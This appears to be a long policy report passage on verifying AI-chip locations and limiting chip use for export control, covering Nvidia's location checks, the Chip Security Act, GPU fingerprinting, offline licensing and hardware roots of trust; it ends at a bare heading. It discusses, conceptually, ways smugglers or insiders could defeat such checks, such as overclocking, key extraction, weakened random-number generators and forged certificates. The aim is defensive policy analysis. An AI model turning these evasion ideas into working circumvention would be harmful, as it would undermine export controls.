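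Nvidia says the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Trading Center's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* points out that nobody can calculate what share this is without knowing how many GPUs ought to be covered. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved computing power equal to 660,000 H100s to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This estimate is not directly comparable with Nvidia's figure, because one newer GPU can count as several H100s. A bigger problem with Nvidia's figure is that, until recently, almost all of the customers it covers had volunteered, and smugglers are unlikely to have done so.

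### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling its requirements new, untested and "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, told MIT Technology Review, according to Infobae's summary, that when he raised the matter in technical conversations, Nvidia's representatives said that of course they could do it. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account or reply to requests for comment.

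Foster's account is weak evidence by itself, since he wants the bill to pass and nobody else has described the conversations. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, also says Nvidia agrees it can verify location in software, but it may be relying on the same conversations. Nvidia's own conduct is better evidence. By late 2025, Nvidia was privately demonstrating a location feature, several months before its trade association called the requirements potentially infeasible. It has since told some customers they must use the finished product.

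Other firms had used similar methods earlier. Reuters reported, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Google already tracked the location of its in-house AI chips and other chips across its data centres for security. Google's task is easier than a regulator's because it owns the buildings, controls the network and has no reason to evade its own checks.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded in September 2026 that pings were the cheapest of the options in the Act, according to Infobae's summary of MIT Technology Review's report. The summary gives no figures, but the finding is plausible because a landmark can ping a thousand chips for little more than the cost of pinging one, whereas inspectors have to travel to every site. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the 2024 study that the technical outline builds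 on, put the cost of setting up a software-based scheme and running it for several years at under $1 million, about the price of 18 Blackwell GPUs. Investigating the alarms would probably cost much more than running the scheme that raises them.

The alternatives to location pings have their own problems. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes on-site inspections as effective but so laborious that they suit only high-risk exports. Video inspections are cheaper, but a dishonest operator could stage one or use AI to generate the footage. Defending Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation, Huang said Nvidia had studied all of the company's deployments and "counted every one" of its GPUs there. Such a count can show that the chips were present that day, but somebody could move them the following week. Pings can continue every day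 at almost no extra cost.

Critics have also argued that the method can't work on a large scale. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, writes that proxy networks can reroute pings fairly easily, that tracking features would create new security weaknesses, and that honest companies would bear the costs while smugglers carried on. Proxies can fool systems that infer location from an internet address, but they are much less effective against timing, because a proxy only makes the chip seem farther away. The security risk depends on the implementation. An agent that only reads data is a smaller risk than a beacon or a remote control built into the chip, but a list of where the world's AI chips are would still attract spies. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about back doors, which Nvidia denies having.

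Hoefer's point about honest companies is harder to answer. Data centres normally block unsolicited outside traffic, so operators would have to open their firewalls to the landmarks and deal with false alarms. Some operators keep their chips off the internet entirely and would have to rely on audits.

The trade association's claim that the check is infeasible could mean that existing chips cannot sign a timed challenge, which the prototypes have disproved. It could also mean that exporters cannot do this reliably for every covered chip, from every designer and on every kind of network, by the Act's deadline. Nvidia's 100,000 GPUs make that look achievable for a cooperative customer with Nvidia hardware. They are much weaker evidence for other designers' chips, and they don't show how often the check would lead to a false accusation or miss a chip that had been moved.

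### What the check assumes

The timing proves where the key is, so it proves where the chip is only if no copy of the key exists outside the chip. Adding landmarks does not help if the key has been copied. Even if nobody copied it during provisioning, the chip's holder could extract it later.

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) points out that Nvidia's Confidential Compute, which supplies the keys for such checks, was not designed to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access. The paper says an attacker might extract a key using a laser scanning microscope or a focused ion beam, which can cut and rewire tiny parts of a circuit. Neither this paper nor the other sources on location checks report anyone extracting a key from an Nvidia GPU this way to fake its location.

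Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler would have to repeat the attack on every GPU and might damage some of them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* makes a similar argument. It concedes that software and firmware checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but notes that anyone running a large data centre on smuggled chips would have to fake the location of many thousands of them. This argument is weaker against a national laboratory that has refined the attack and can repeat it with little effort, or against someone who gets a whole file of keys from the factory.

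The check also assumes that the chip stays online. If nothing happens when a chip stops reporting, a smuggler doesn't need to fake its location. In October 2026, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), US authorities arrested a man accused of sending servers with more than $300 million worth of GPUs to China under paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore. The buyers of such servers can choose not to install Nvidia's agent and can block all contact with Nvidia's servers.

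Someone therefore has to notice when a chip stops responding, which requires a list of the chips that should be responding, their owners and their expected locations. The technical outline recommends such a registry, along with a duty to report when a chip is sold or taken out of service. The June text of the Act would let the Secretary keep a record of chips, which could serve this purpose. A chip may also stop responding because it has failed, its network is down or its data centre has closed for repairs. If 2,000 GPUs stop responding in the same week, officials have good reason to visit, but not yet proof of a crime.

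By the time a location check shows that chips have moved, they may be in China, and the check cannot switch them off. It could still deter the company that bought them, which would have to explain where they went and might lose access to more. This would do little to deter a shell company, so Nvidia and its distributors would still need to check new customers before shipping.

Even a perfect location check does not show who is using the chip. A cloud provider can rent a GPU in Malaysia to an approved customer one month and a barred Chinese customer the next, and the pings will look the same. The Commerce Department addresses this with separate rules on remote access, which have been in force since 19 November 2026. Nvidia says it is applying them worldwide.

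The reports on Fleet Intelligence describe servers run by Nvidia, which leaves the government dependent on a company that profits from every chip it sells. The government would be less dependent if BIS or a contractor ran its own landmarks and used Nvidia's certificates only to identify the chips. The outline describes a method of combining measurements that gives a correct result even if someone has compromised a fraction of the landmarks. Nvidia would still have to be honest about which keys belong to real chips.

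### Fingerprints instead of keys

Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by its physical quirks, so there would be no stored key to steal. No two chips are perfectly identical, and software can measure some of the differences. The idea began as a concern about web privacy. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) used small variations between GPUs to tell apart users' devices that looked identical to existing tracking methods.

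In the proposed scheme, someone runs a measuring program on each GPU before it is sold, using many random numbers as seeds. Each seed produces a different fingerprint on each chip, and the fingerprints go into a database. Later, a landmark sends the chip one of these seeds, and the chip runs the program and returns the fingerprint. The landmark compares it with the record and checks how long the reply took. A landmark uses each seed only once, so a smuggler can't store an old answer and send it again.

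The program runs one thread on each of the GPU's many processing units, and the threads race to read and increase a shared counter. The order in which they succeed depends partly on tiny differences in the hardware. The seed determines which threads take part and how long they wait, and the program repeats the race many times to build a fingerprint.

Tee and Happel tested this with 480 runs on 24 rented H200s, using two seeds and ten runs per seed on each GPU. For each GPU and seed, they treated eight runs as the registered record and tried to match the other two to the right chip. A single run matched correctly 98.8% of the time. Using the better match of two runs raised this to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%.

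The result is promising for a workshop paper, but the test was much easier than catching a smuggler. It always picked the closest match among 24 known chips. A real check has to accept a reply only if it is close enough to one chip's record, and reject fakes from chips or simulations that aren't in the database. Tee and Happel found that fingerprints from the same GPU occasionally varied a lot, which would make it hard to set the threshold for accepting a reply. They also say the method needs testing on more chips and seeds, over time, after transport and restarts, and at different temperatures.

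The program's speed may be a more serious problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, which the landmark has to subtract to find the signal's travel time. If a smuggler could finish the program just 1% faster, perhaps by overclocking the GPU, the 29 ms saved would cover 2,900 km, more than enough to hide a move from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen. Tee and Happel recognise this risk, and the risk that someone could simulate a chip well enough to predict its answers. A shorter program would reduce the time a smuggler could save, but it would probably also produce a less distinctive fingerprint.

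Registration would also take time. Weekly checks for five years would need 260 unused seeds. At eight runs per seed, as in the experiment, registering them would take about 1.7 hours on each GPU before sale, and daily checks would require nearly 12 hours. The database would also have to stay secret, because anyone who copied it could answer the challenges without the chip. Using fingerprints would shift the need for trust from whoever loads the keys to whoever records the fingerprints.

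### What Nvidia can do without TSMC

Everything in the timed check is firmware, software, servers or contract terms, and Nvidia controls most of it. Nvidia could extend attestation to Hopper chips, let BIS run its own landmarks, and publish test results from the countries where smuggling is most common. It could also require regular location replies for partner status everywhere, for warranty service or for buying more chips. CNAS (2025), a report on countering chip smuggling from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, recommends that designers add software that lets owners prove their chips are not in China. It does not discuss changing how foundries make the chips.

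A law that required all this would have to bind Nvidia, or the exporters who depend on Nvidia's signature, and give customers a reason to keep their chips connected. TSMC would not have to do anything. Fingerprints would change little, because Nvidia or a contractor could record them after packaging, and the program uses variations that already exist in every chip.

The main thing Nvidia can't add to a chip it has already sold is better protection against key extraction, which would need new circuits in a later generation. Existing chips also keep any weaknesses they left the factory with. Nvidia can start checking locations without asking TSMC for anything new, but it still relies on the fab having built the key storage as designed and on the test site not having kept a copy of the keys.

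## Usage limits imposed by the chip designer

A usage limit blocks or slows certain work on a chip, wherever the chip is. A location check can show that a chip has reached China, but it doesn't stop the chip from working there. Nvidia and Intel have both put usage limits on their products to sell the same silicon at different prices, steer it to particular customers or keep it within export rules.

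### Nvidia's mining limiter

In early 2021, miners of the cryptocurrency Ether were buying graphics cards that Nvidia had designed for video games. Miners earn money by repeating a calculation called hashing, so a faster card earns more. TechSpot's *Nvidia beta driver removes GeForce RTX 3060 crypto mining limiter* cites a calculator's estimate that a single RTX 3070 made more than $180 a month in profit. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced that Nvidia would halve the mining speed of its next card, the RTX 3060. Nvidia launched a separate line of processors for miners at the same time, so it had a commercial reason to keep the two markets apart.

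Nvidia put the RTX 3060's mining limit in the driver, the software through which a computer controls the graphics card. According to ITPro's *Nvidia's RTX 3060 GPU will self-throttle if used for crypto mining*, the driver detected features of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut mining efficiency by about 50%. The card mined currencies that used different algorithms at full speed.

Users can easily replace a driver, so Nvidia tied the driver for its cryptocurrency mining limiter to the card. It first said that nobody could hack the software to remove the limiter. It then made the narrower claim to PC Gamer that "end users" could not remove it, because of a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware (*Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*).

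About three weeks after the card went on sale, Nvidia accidentally disabled the limiter in some configurations by releasing a developer driver that contained internal code. Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reports that Nvidia admitted the mistake and restored the limiter in a later driver. But owners who had already downloaded the old driver could keep using it unless the card refused to run it. Developers of mining software later found other ways around the limiter, and Ethereum ended mining in September 2022.

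Nvidia needed nothing from the foundry to impose this limit. It exempted cards already sold, and PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'* notes that their owners could update their drivers and keep mining. A government that wanted to limit chips already in use would be asking Nvidia to do something it chose not to do in 2021.

### Slower links in the A800 and H800

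Large AI models run on many GPUs that constantly exchange data. The US export rules of October 2022 restricted chips that combined high computing power with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and later the H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with slower links for the Chinese market. The A800's links ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of the A100's 600.

It is not publicly clear how Nvidia imposed this limit. Staff at the test site could have switched off some of the link circuits with fuses, or Nvidia could have restricted them in firmware. Fuses would be harder for a buyer to reverse. In either case Nvidia probably used the same silicon as in the unrestricted chips, so the foundry would not have needed new masks.

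There is no well-known case of a buyer restoring the missing speed, but the limit was not very severe. If an A100 spends 20% of a training run waiting for data from other chips, cutting the link speed to two-thirds makes the whole run take 10% longer (0.8 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.1). Programmers can reduce that delay by sending less data or by sending it while the chip is doing other work.

Nvidia seems to have helped at least one customer do this kind of work. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to 'Co-Design' DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) describes a letter from John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee. Citing records, Moolenaar wrote that Nvidia's technical support had helped the Chinese AI company DeepSeek get cutting-edge performance from its R1 model on H800s. Nvidia called this "an optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks and hardware". Moolenaar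 criticizes Nvidia's sales to China, and chip companies normally help customers use their chips well. Even so, the case shows that a limit can stay in place on every chip and fail to achieve its purpose. In October 2023 the Commerce Department stopped using link speed as a test and restricted both chips.

A draft US rule from 2026 might require a licence even for an order of fewer than 1,000 chips unless the manufacturer monitored the chips' use and disabled any linking between them, according to Gamereactor's *U.S legislation to force foreign investment when purchasing AI chips*, which relays a Reuters report. "Manufacturer" here presumably means a company like Nvidia, since TSMC has no contact with a chip once its customer has it.

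### Paid features at Intel

Intel has sold processors with working circuits switched off and then charged customers to switch them on. In 2010 it offered a $50 upgrade that unlocked extra memory and faster multitasking on a cheap Pentium. Its later On Demand programme did the same for specialised circuits in some Xeon server processors. Intel issues a signed licence for one processor, and the owner's server writes it into memory inside that processor. The processor then checks the licence and turns the feature on after a restart.

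Intel runs its own fabs, but a fabless designer could impose the same kind of limit, because the fab makes identical circuits for every buyer and the limit depends on settings, firmware and keys that the designer controls. No widely used way around Intel's licences seems to have appeared. This may be because the protection is well engineered, or because few people will spend months attacking a processor to save $50.

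### Offline licensing

Offline licensing would apply a similar method to the whole chip, with licences that run out. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) worked out a minimal version that Nvidia or another designer might deliver as a firmware update. It is simpler than his design with thousands of security blocks and needs no new circuits. The chip does not have to be connected to anything, because its owner can request licences by email and load them as files.

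Each licence is a small file containing a number of clock cycles (ticks of the chip's internal clock), the identity of the chip it is for, and a serial number. A regulator signs the file with its private key, and the chip's firmware contains the matching public key.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. An H100's clock runs at up to about 2 billion cycles a second, so the licence lasts

10¹⁵ / (2 × 10⁹) = 500,000 seconds, or about 5.8 days.

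Suppose the chip has used licences up to number 11, and its owner loads number 12. When the chip starts, its firmware checks that the licence names this chip, that 12 is higher than 11, that the allowance is a sensible number and that the regulator's signature is genuine. If these checks pass, the firmware records number 12 as used, adds 10¹⁵ cycles to the chip's meter and lets the chip work. The meter counts down with each clock cycle. When it reaches zero, the chip stops and looks for number 13.

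If the owner loads number 12 again, the chip rejects it because 12 is no longer higher than the last number used. A copy loaded on the neighbouring chip fails because the identity does not match, and changing 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ makes the signature invalid. If the owner turns the chip off after three days, the remaining 2.8 days are lost because this version does not save the meter reading.

The licence has no expiry date and lasts until the chip has used it up. An owner could therefore stockpile licences and keep using the chip for months after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie proposes that the regulator send new licences only after the chip attests that it has used its old ones. An expiry date would be simpler, but the chip would need a clock that its owner could not turn back.

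Cycles measure time, so a regulator can learn little from them about what the chip did. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the arithmetic commonly used for training, so one licence covers up to 5 × 10²⁰ operations. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which would take at least 20,000 of these licences. The regulator could not tell from the licences alone whether the chips had trained one enormous model or thousands of small ones. Petrie chose cycles because he wanted to turn chips on or off. He thinks this is probably easier than what Nvidia attempted in 2021, since the firmware does not have to recognise the type of work.

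### How the firmware could fail

Nvidia's accident with the developer driver is the kind of failure Petrie worries about. The root of trust accepts any firmware the designer signed, including old versions from before licensing began. Rollback protection blocks those old versions by storing a minimum version number that can only go up. If the minimum is 8, the chip rejects version 7 even though its signature is genuine. But if version 8 has a flaw, anyone who keeps a chip on that version can exploit the flaw indefinitely.

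The record of used licences needs the same protection, because an owner who could restore the memory to an earlier state could use one licence forever. Petrie suggests recording them in spare fuses, which nobody can reset, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of these. If each licence uses one fuse and the chip has 100 spare fuses, licences of 5.8 days will last about 19 months in total. To last five years, each licence would have to cover about 18 days. With only 20 spare fuses, each would have to cover about three months, and a smuggled chip with a fresh licence could run for that long. Restarts make this worse, because every restart wastes the rest of the current licence.

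A chip without enough secure memory could instead send the regulator a new random number each time it started and wait for a signed reply. An old reply would not match the new number, so the chip would not need to remember which licences it had used. The chip's owner would need a reliable way to reach the regulator after every restart.

Anyone with either of two private keys could defeat the scheme. The regulator's key would let them write unlimited licences, which is why Petrie suggests that several regulators might have to sign each one. The designer's key would let them sign firmware that has no licence check. The designer's own staff could also do this, so the regulator has to trust the designer even if the regulator's own key is secure.

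Petrie thinks the designer should not decide who gets a licence, because it might approve one to avoid bad publicity, though it could distribute licences that the regulator has approved. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a looser arrangement in which chips need periodic authorisation from "the compute provider". That would be quicker to set up, but the provider would lose business whenever it refused authorisation.

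### What existing chips could support

Nvidia's product documents for the H100 list code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation. Petrie infers that the chip has the essential features for offline licensing, though the documents do not include the amount of free secure memory. He estimates, without access to the chip's internal design, that a proof of concept would take three months to develop and a more robust version six, with deployment possible within a year.

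| Part of the scheme | On existing chips | What new circuits could add |
|---|---|---|
| Checking signatures | Firmware can do it | A checker that works even if the firmware is compromised |
| Rejecting old firmware | The H100 already can | Little |
| Remembering used licences | Possible if there are enough spare fuses | A large counter that only goes up |
| Measuring use | Firmware can read the clock | Several protected meters that check each other |
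| Stopping the chip | Firmware can halt it | Switches built into the circuits that do the work |
| Resisting physical attack | Weak | Sensors and shielding that detect tampering |

Some items in the last column do not need the fab. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that a packaging firm could add physical tamper resistance to a chip at the end of manufacture.

Chips already in customers' hands are a different problem, because their owners would have to install firmware that can only make the chips less useful to them. Petrie suggests requiring the update by law if possible. Otherwise, Nvidia could make it a condition of the warranty, and BIS a condition of easy approval for future purchases. These measures might work on a large cloud company, but they would not work on someone who has smuggled chips into China and has neither a warranty nor any hope of a licence.

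### New circuits and the foundry's part

Two published estimates of how long new hardware would take both rely on *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, so they do not independently confirm each other. Petrie gives two to four years before more secure chips could be on sale. Ansari cites 18 months to four years for development plus four years for deployment, a total of five and a half to eight years. Ansari also cites an assessment that rates on-chip mechanisms low in technological readiness because no working prototypes exist, which makes the shorter figure look optimistic.

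The second delay arises because old chips keep working after new ones go on sale. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and every new chip had the circuit, chips without it would still provide half the total after one year and a sixteenth after four.

TSMC would treat the changed layout as it would any new product's, checking it against its manufacturing rules and running trial wafers with the new masks. The designer tests the first chips and sends a revised layout if it finds a fault. Each version takes a few months to make in an advanced fab.

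The number of masks that must change depends on the feature. Adding a new public key to memory fixed by the mask pattern might change only one mask, while adding thousands of security blocks across the chip would require almost a full new set. Masks for an advanced chip cost millions of dollars, so designers would much rather save a large change for the next generation, which needs new masks anyway. A mandate that let them wait would add little to the foundry's work, but one that required changes to a chip already in production would force the designer to pay for new masks and the foundry to fit extra trial runs into its schedule.

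### The holder's reason to fight back

An honest company loses almost nothing when its chips report their location, so only smugglers have much reason to fake the report. A usage limit takes something from every owner, which gives even law-abiding owners a reason to evade it. If a limiter halves the income from a card that earns $180 a month, its owner loses $90 a month, and a miner with 1,000 such cards loses $90,000 a month.

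Much more money is at stake with AI chips. At about $55,000 each, 10,000 Blackwell GPUs cost $550 million. A smuggler whose chips would otherwise stop working could spend $50 million looking for a flaw and still come out far ahead if the flaw was cheap to exploit on each chip, as software flaws usually are. Petrie therefore prioritizes stopping attacks that work on thousands of chips at low cost, and worries less about those that need delicate work on each one. O'Gara and colleagues likewise expect strong incentives to evade such mechanisms and want protection against skilled, well-funded attackers.

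Licensing has one large advantage over location checks, which depend on someone noticing that a chip has stopped responding. A chip that needs licences stops working when its allowance runs out, even if it has no contact with the outside world. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that imperfect firmware controls are still useful because they can reduce the number of smuggled chips that work. This seems right for ordinary smugglers, but it is less reassuring about a state, which could pay for the expensive attack once and then repeat it.

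Mistakes also do more harm. A false alarm from a location check leads to a phone call or a visit, but a lost licence or a failure of the regulator's computers could halt a hospital's AI service or a training run worth millions. Foreign customers would have to accept that officials in Washington could stop their data centres by doing nothing. In return, they might get chips that export rules would otherwise deny them. O'Gara and colleagues raise this possibility but warn that governments might need extremely high confidence in the mechanism before relaxing the rules.

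### Foster's plan for 2027

In 2025, Representative Bill Foster told Reuters that he planned a bill to track chips and to prevent them from booting if they were not properly licensed. The Chip Security Act covers only tracking and does not require a kill switch.

In November 2026 Foster said he would introduce stricter legislation in the new year. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), it would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, which would have to be verified before a chip could connect. According to Infobae's summary, he also told MIT Technology Review that the scandal over Nvidia and Megaspeed had increased his colleagues' support for pressure to verify chips' locations. That support may not extend to a law that can shut down a customer's chips.

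Foster has not published a text, and much depends on what "connect" means. If the check happens when a chip joins the internet or a cloud service, a smuggler could run an isolated cluster without a licence. If the chip must pass the check before it can link to other GPUs, a smuggler could use chips individually but could not easily train a large model. Only a check before the chip does any work would match Petrie's design or Foster's 2025 plan.

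As with location pings, any of these would have to bind Nvidia or make its sales depend on compliance. The bill would also have to specify whether it covers chips already sold and chips used inside the United States. If Congress passed it at the end of 2027, Petrie's estimate suggests a firmware version could follow by the end of 2028. If designers waited for the law before starting on new circuits, Ansari's figures imply that development would finish between mid-2029 and the end of 2031, and that widespread use would come between mid-2033 and the end of 2035.

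## Hardware roots of trust from Apple, Google, Nvidia and the Caliptra project

Location checks and firmware licences both rely on the chip's root of trust. Companies without fabs, such as Apple and Google, design security hardware for phones and servers and pay other firms to make it. This partly supports the argument that a mandate can leave fabs out because such companies already get trustworthy security hardware from foundries. They have good ways of keeping a chip's secrets from the people who test it, but they still depend on the foundry to build the circuits as drawn.

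### Four designs and their adversaries

Apple's Secure Enclave is an isolated processor inside the main chip of iPhones, Macs and other Apple devices. Apple's *The Secure Enclave* explains that each device has a unique secret number, the UID, which it uses to encrypt its files. If a thief moves the storage to another device, the files are unreadable.

Titan is a small, separate chip that Google puts in its servers and network equipment. When a server starts, Titan holds back the main processor until it has checked the signature on the processor's boot firmware. According to Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip*, this lets Google identify what the machine has run from the first instruction. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* lists Titan chips as a use of OpenTitan, an open-source design that the non-profit lowRISC maintains. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production*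 (2026) points out that other firms can buy OpenTitan chips from a supplier or manufacture their own.

The root of trust in Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs supports confidential computing, which lets customers rent GPUs from a cloud company without letting it read their data. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) notes that for this to work, the server's main processor must also have similar protection, such as Intel's or AMD's.

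Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust that firms can build into their chips, including data-centre GPUs. It takes up only about a quarter of a square millimetre. The CHIPS Alliance (2025), the open-source group that hosts the project, lists AMD, Microsoft and Nvidia as contributors to the specification. Google and Microsoft have committed to using Caliptra in their own cloud chips, and AMD in its server processors.

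Most of these designs face less resistance from the hardware's owner than a governance feature would. Google owns the servers that its Titan chips protect, and an iPhone's owner usually wants the Secure Enclave to work, but the owner of a smuggled AI chip wants its root of trust to fail.

Nvidia's design serves the most similar purpose, because confidential computing has to protect a customer from the company that holds the GPU. But Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, confirm Tee and Happel's point that the design does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. The Caliptra specification also excludes attacks that open the package or strip away the chip's layers.

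### How a chip gets its identity

A chip calculates its private and public keys from a secret that exists only on that chip. The designer then certifies the public key by signing a statement that the key belongs to a genuine chip.

Google provisions Titan chips at an outside test company, in a secure room with a camera in each corner and a door that should open only in an emergency. Nobody is in the room while the machines work. Google Cloud describes the process in unusual detail:

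1. An automated handler connects the new chip to a "Scribe", another Titan chip, which Google has covered in epoxy with tamper-evident markings. The Scribe sends the new chip its provisioning firmware.
2. The new chip checks the signature on the firmware, using a public key in memory whose contents the masks fix.
3. The firmware generates a secret with the chip's own random-number generator and burns it into the fuses. The Scribe never learns the secret.
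4. The chip calculates its keys and gives the Scribe a record that contains the public key.
5. The Scribe signs the record and uploads it to Google's registry.

When Google later installs a server, its systems look up the Titan chip's public key in the registry. Stealing a Scribe would not help a forger much, because the Scribe keeps its signing key in memory that is erased when the power is off. It has to fetch an encrypted copy of the key from Google each time it starts.

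Since the A9 chip in 2015, Apple's Secure Enclave has generated its own secret, the UID, and written it to fuses inside the chip, so neither Apple nor its suppliers can see or store it. Apple mainly uses the UID to encrypt data on the device, which does not require a certificate.

OpenTitan and Caliptra let the designer choose whether the chip generates its own secret or equipment at the test site injects one. OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning* describes an injection process in which a protected server, the "provisioning appliance", generates the secrets and encrypts them so that only the intended chip can decrypt them. The test machine that passes them on handles only the encrypted version.

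Nvidia stores a private key in each GPU's fuses during manufacture and says it never exposes this key to software, firmware or the host computer. *Nvidia Hopper H100*, a page from the confidential-computing software vendor Edgeless Systems, adds that Nvidia's certificate authority certifies each H100's public key. Nertney and Mandakolathur do not say whether the GPU generates the private key or receives it from factory equipment. Nvidia's promise covers what can read the key once it is in the fuses, so it does not cover any equipment that may have put it there.

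| Design | Where the secret comes from | Who outside the chip could see it | Who certifies the public key | What limits test access afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Secure Enclave (A9 and later) | The chip | Nobody, if the chip works as designed | No certificate needed to encrypt the device's data | Debugging ports cannot read the UID |
| Google Titan | The chip | Nobody, if the chip works as designed | Google, using the Scribe's signed record | Fuses, in versions based on OpenTitan |
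| OpenTitan | The chip or a provisioning appliance | The appliance, if it injects the secret | The firm that produces the chip | Fuses and password-like tokens |
| Caliptra | The chip or outside equipment | The equipment sees a scrambled version, if it injects the secret | The chip vendor, and the buyer if it wishes | Fuses, tokens and signatures |
| Nvidia Hopper and Blackwell | Not stated in Nvidia's white paper | Unclear during manufacture | Nvidia | The GPU disables its debugging port in confidential mode |

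### Closing test access

Test staff need deep access to a new chip to find faults, and anyone who kept that access could read or change almost anything on the chip. OpenTitan and Caliptra chips therefore move through a series of states recorded in fuses, so that a chip can't go back to an earlier state.

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* starts with a "raw" chip on which almost nothing works. A tester uses a token, similar to a password, to open test access and check the circuits. The tester can then lock the chip, for example before shipping it to another site. The tester uses a second token to move the chip to the manufacturing state, then adds the secret and other permanent settings and obtains the certificate. The chip then enters its production state, with debugging closed.

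The designer can still reopen debugging on a Caliptra chip in production by signing a request, and can grant up to eight levels of access. This is useful when a customer returns a faulty chip, but a regulator has to trust whoever holds the signing key. OpenTitan has a separate state for returned chips, in which debugging works again after the hardware erases the owner's data. According to OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle*, a chip in the most restrictive production state can never enter the return state. A mandate could require Nvidia to ship AI chips in an equivalent production state, although Nvidia would then find faults harder to diagnose.

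Caliptra also defends against a tester who leaves debugging open. The chip includes its debugging state when it calculates its later keys and certificates, so a chip with an open debugging port cannot pass as a locked one. A server that checks these certificates could reject the open chip remotely.

### Secrets from inside and outside the chip

Injection creates a place where someone could steal many secrets at once. A Caliptra secret is 512 bits, or 64 bytes, so the secrets for 100,000 chips would fit in a 6.4-megabyte file, which an employee could copy to a memory stick in a second. If every chip generates its own secret and works as designed, no such file exists, and a thief has to attack the chips one at a time.

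A designer may still want to inject secrets because it is easier to test one high-quality random-number generator thoroughly than to be sure of the small ones in 100,000 chips. Older designs may also lack the circuits to generate a secret and write it to the fuses without outside help.

Caliptra reduces the risk by storing the secret in the fuses in scrambled form. Each time the chip starts, its hardware unscrambles the secret with a key that the designer has built into the circuits. A dishonest tester who copies the scrambled version cannot calculate the chip's private key without this built-in key. But the foundry has the layout file, from which a skilled engineer could probably recover the built-in key. The foundry and the test site could therefore calculate the private key by working together, although neither could easily do so alone.

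OpenTitan makes this assumption explicit. It does not trust the foundry or the test site with secrets, but it assumes that they do not collude to defeat the check that a chip is genuine before the appliance provisions it. That is reasonable for two unrelated companies in different countries, but less so if one company does both jobs or one state can give orders to both. A designer worried about collusion could have TSMC make the wafers and hire an independent firm, such as Amkor in Arizona, to test and provision the chips.

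A government can require all these precautions by regulating the designer, which would put the circuits in its layout and the procedures in its contract with the test site.

### What the designer still has to trust

Even if a chip generates its own secret, the test site could request a certificate for something that isn't a chip. Suppose it tests 10,000 good GPUs and sends Nvidia 10,001 certificate requests. The extra request comes from an employee's laptop, which generated its own keys. If Nvidia signs it, the laptop can answer location checks from anywhere as though it were a GPU. Comparing certificates with finished chips would reveal the extra one, unless the employee had recorded a good chip as scrap or used the identity of a chip that had failed.

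The CHIPS Alliance acknowledges that the first version of Caliptra did not fully prevent someone between the chip and the signing equipment from substituting a different certificate request. In version 2.0, the chip attaches an authentication code to its request, and the signing equipment checks the code before issuing a certificate. A forger would need the key used to generate that code as well as access to the connection.

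Attackers could also target the signing equipment. For its network switch trays, Nvidia places a certificate authority at each manufacturing facility, subordinate to one at its headquarters. If it does the same for GPUs, someone who took over one facility's authority could certify any number of fake GPUs until Nvidia noticed and revoked that authority. Revoking it might also invalidate the certificates of genuine chips from the same facility.

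Neither the designer nor the test site can easily tell whether the foundry built the random-number generator as designed. Someone at the foundry could alter it so that the secrets looked random but took only about 4.3 billion (2³²) possible values. Anyone who knew about the change could then try every value and compare the result with a chip's public key, which would take at most 72 minutes at a million guesses a second. Apple's generator processes its raw noise with a cipher-based algorithm. This is good practice, but such processing can make even weak noise pass ordinary randomness tests.

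A registry of public keys might catch a crude version of the attack. Among a million chips with only 4.3 billion possible secrets, about 116 pairs would probably share a key. The saboteur could avoid these duplicates by mixing each chip's serial number into its secret.

The fuses also require trust in the foundry. A foundry that added a hidden way to read them could recover the secret from any chip it obtained, no matter how carefully the test site had handled that secret.

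Anyone can read Caliptra's public code and look for mistakes or back doors that the designers put there, but this solves only part of the problem. The specification leaves out integration with the foundry's components, analogue circuits, physical countermeasures and the initial setup at the test site. The excluded parts seem to include the source of random noise and the fuse blocks, which chip firms often license from the foundry or a specialist.

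Baker and colleagues want leading AI chips to use thoroughly vetted open designs for their security features. They also list checking a scanned layout against the designer's code as an unsolved research problem. A published design would make it harder for Nvidia to hide a weakness in the code, but a buyer in Beijing could not tell from it whether the chip they received matches.

### Adding trust after the factory

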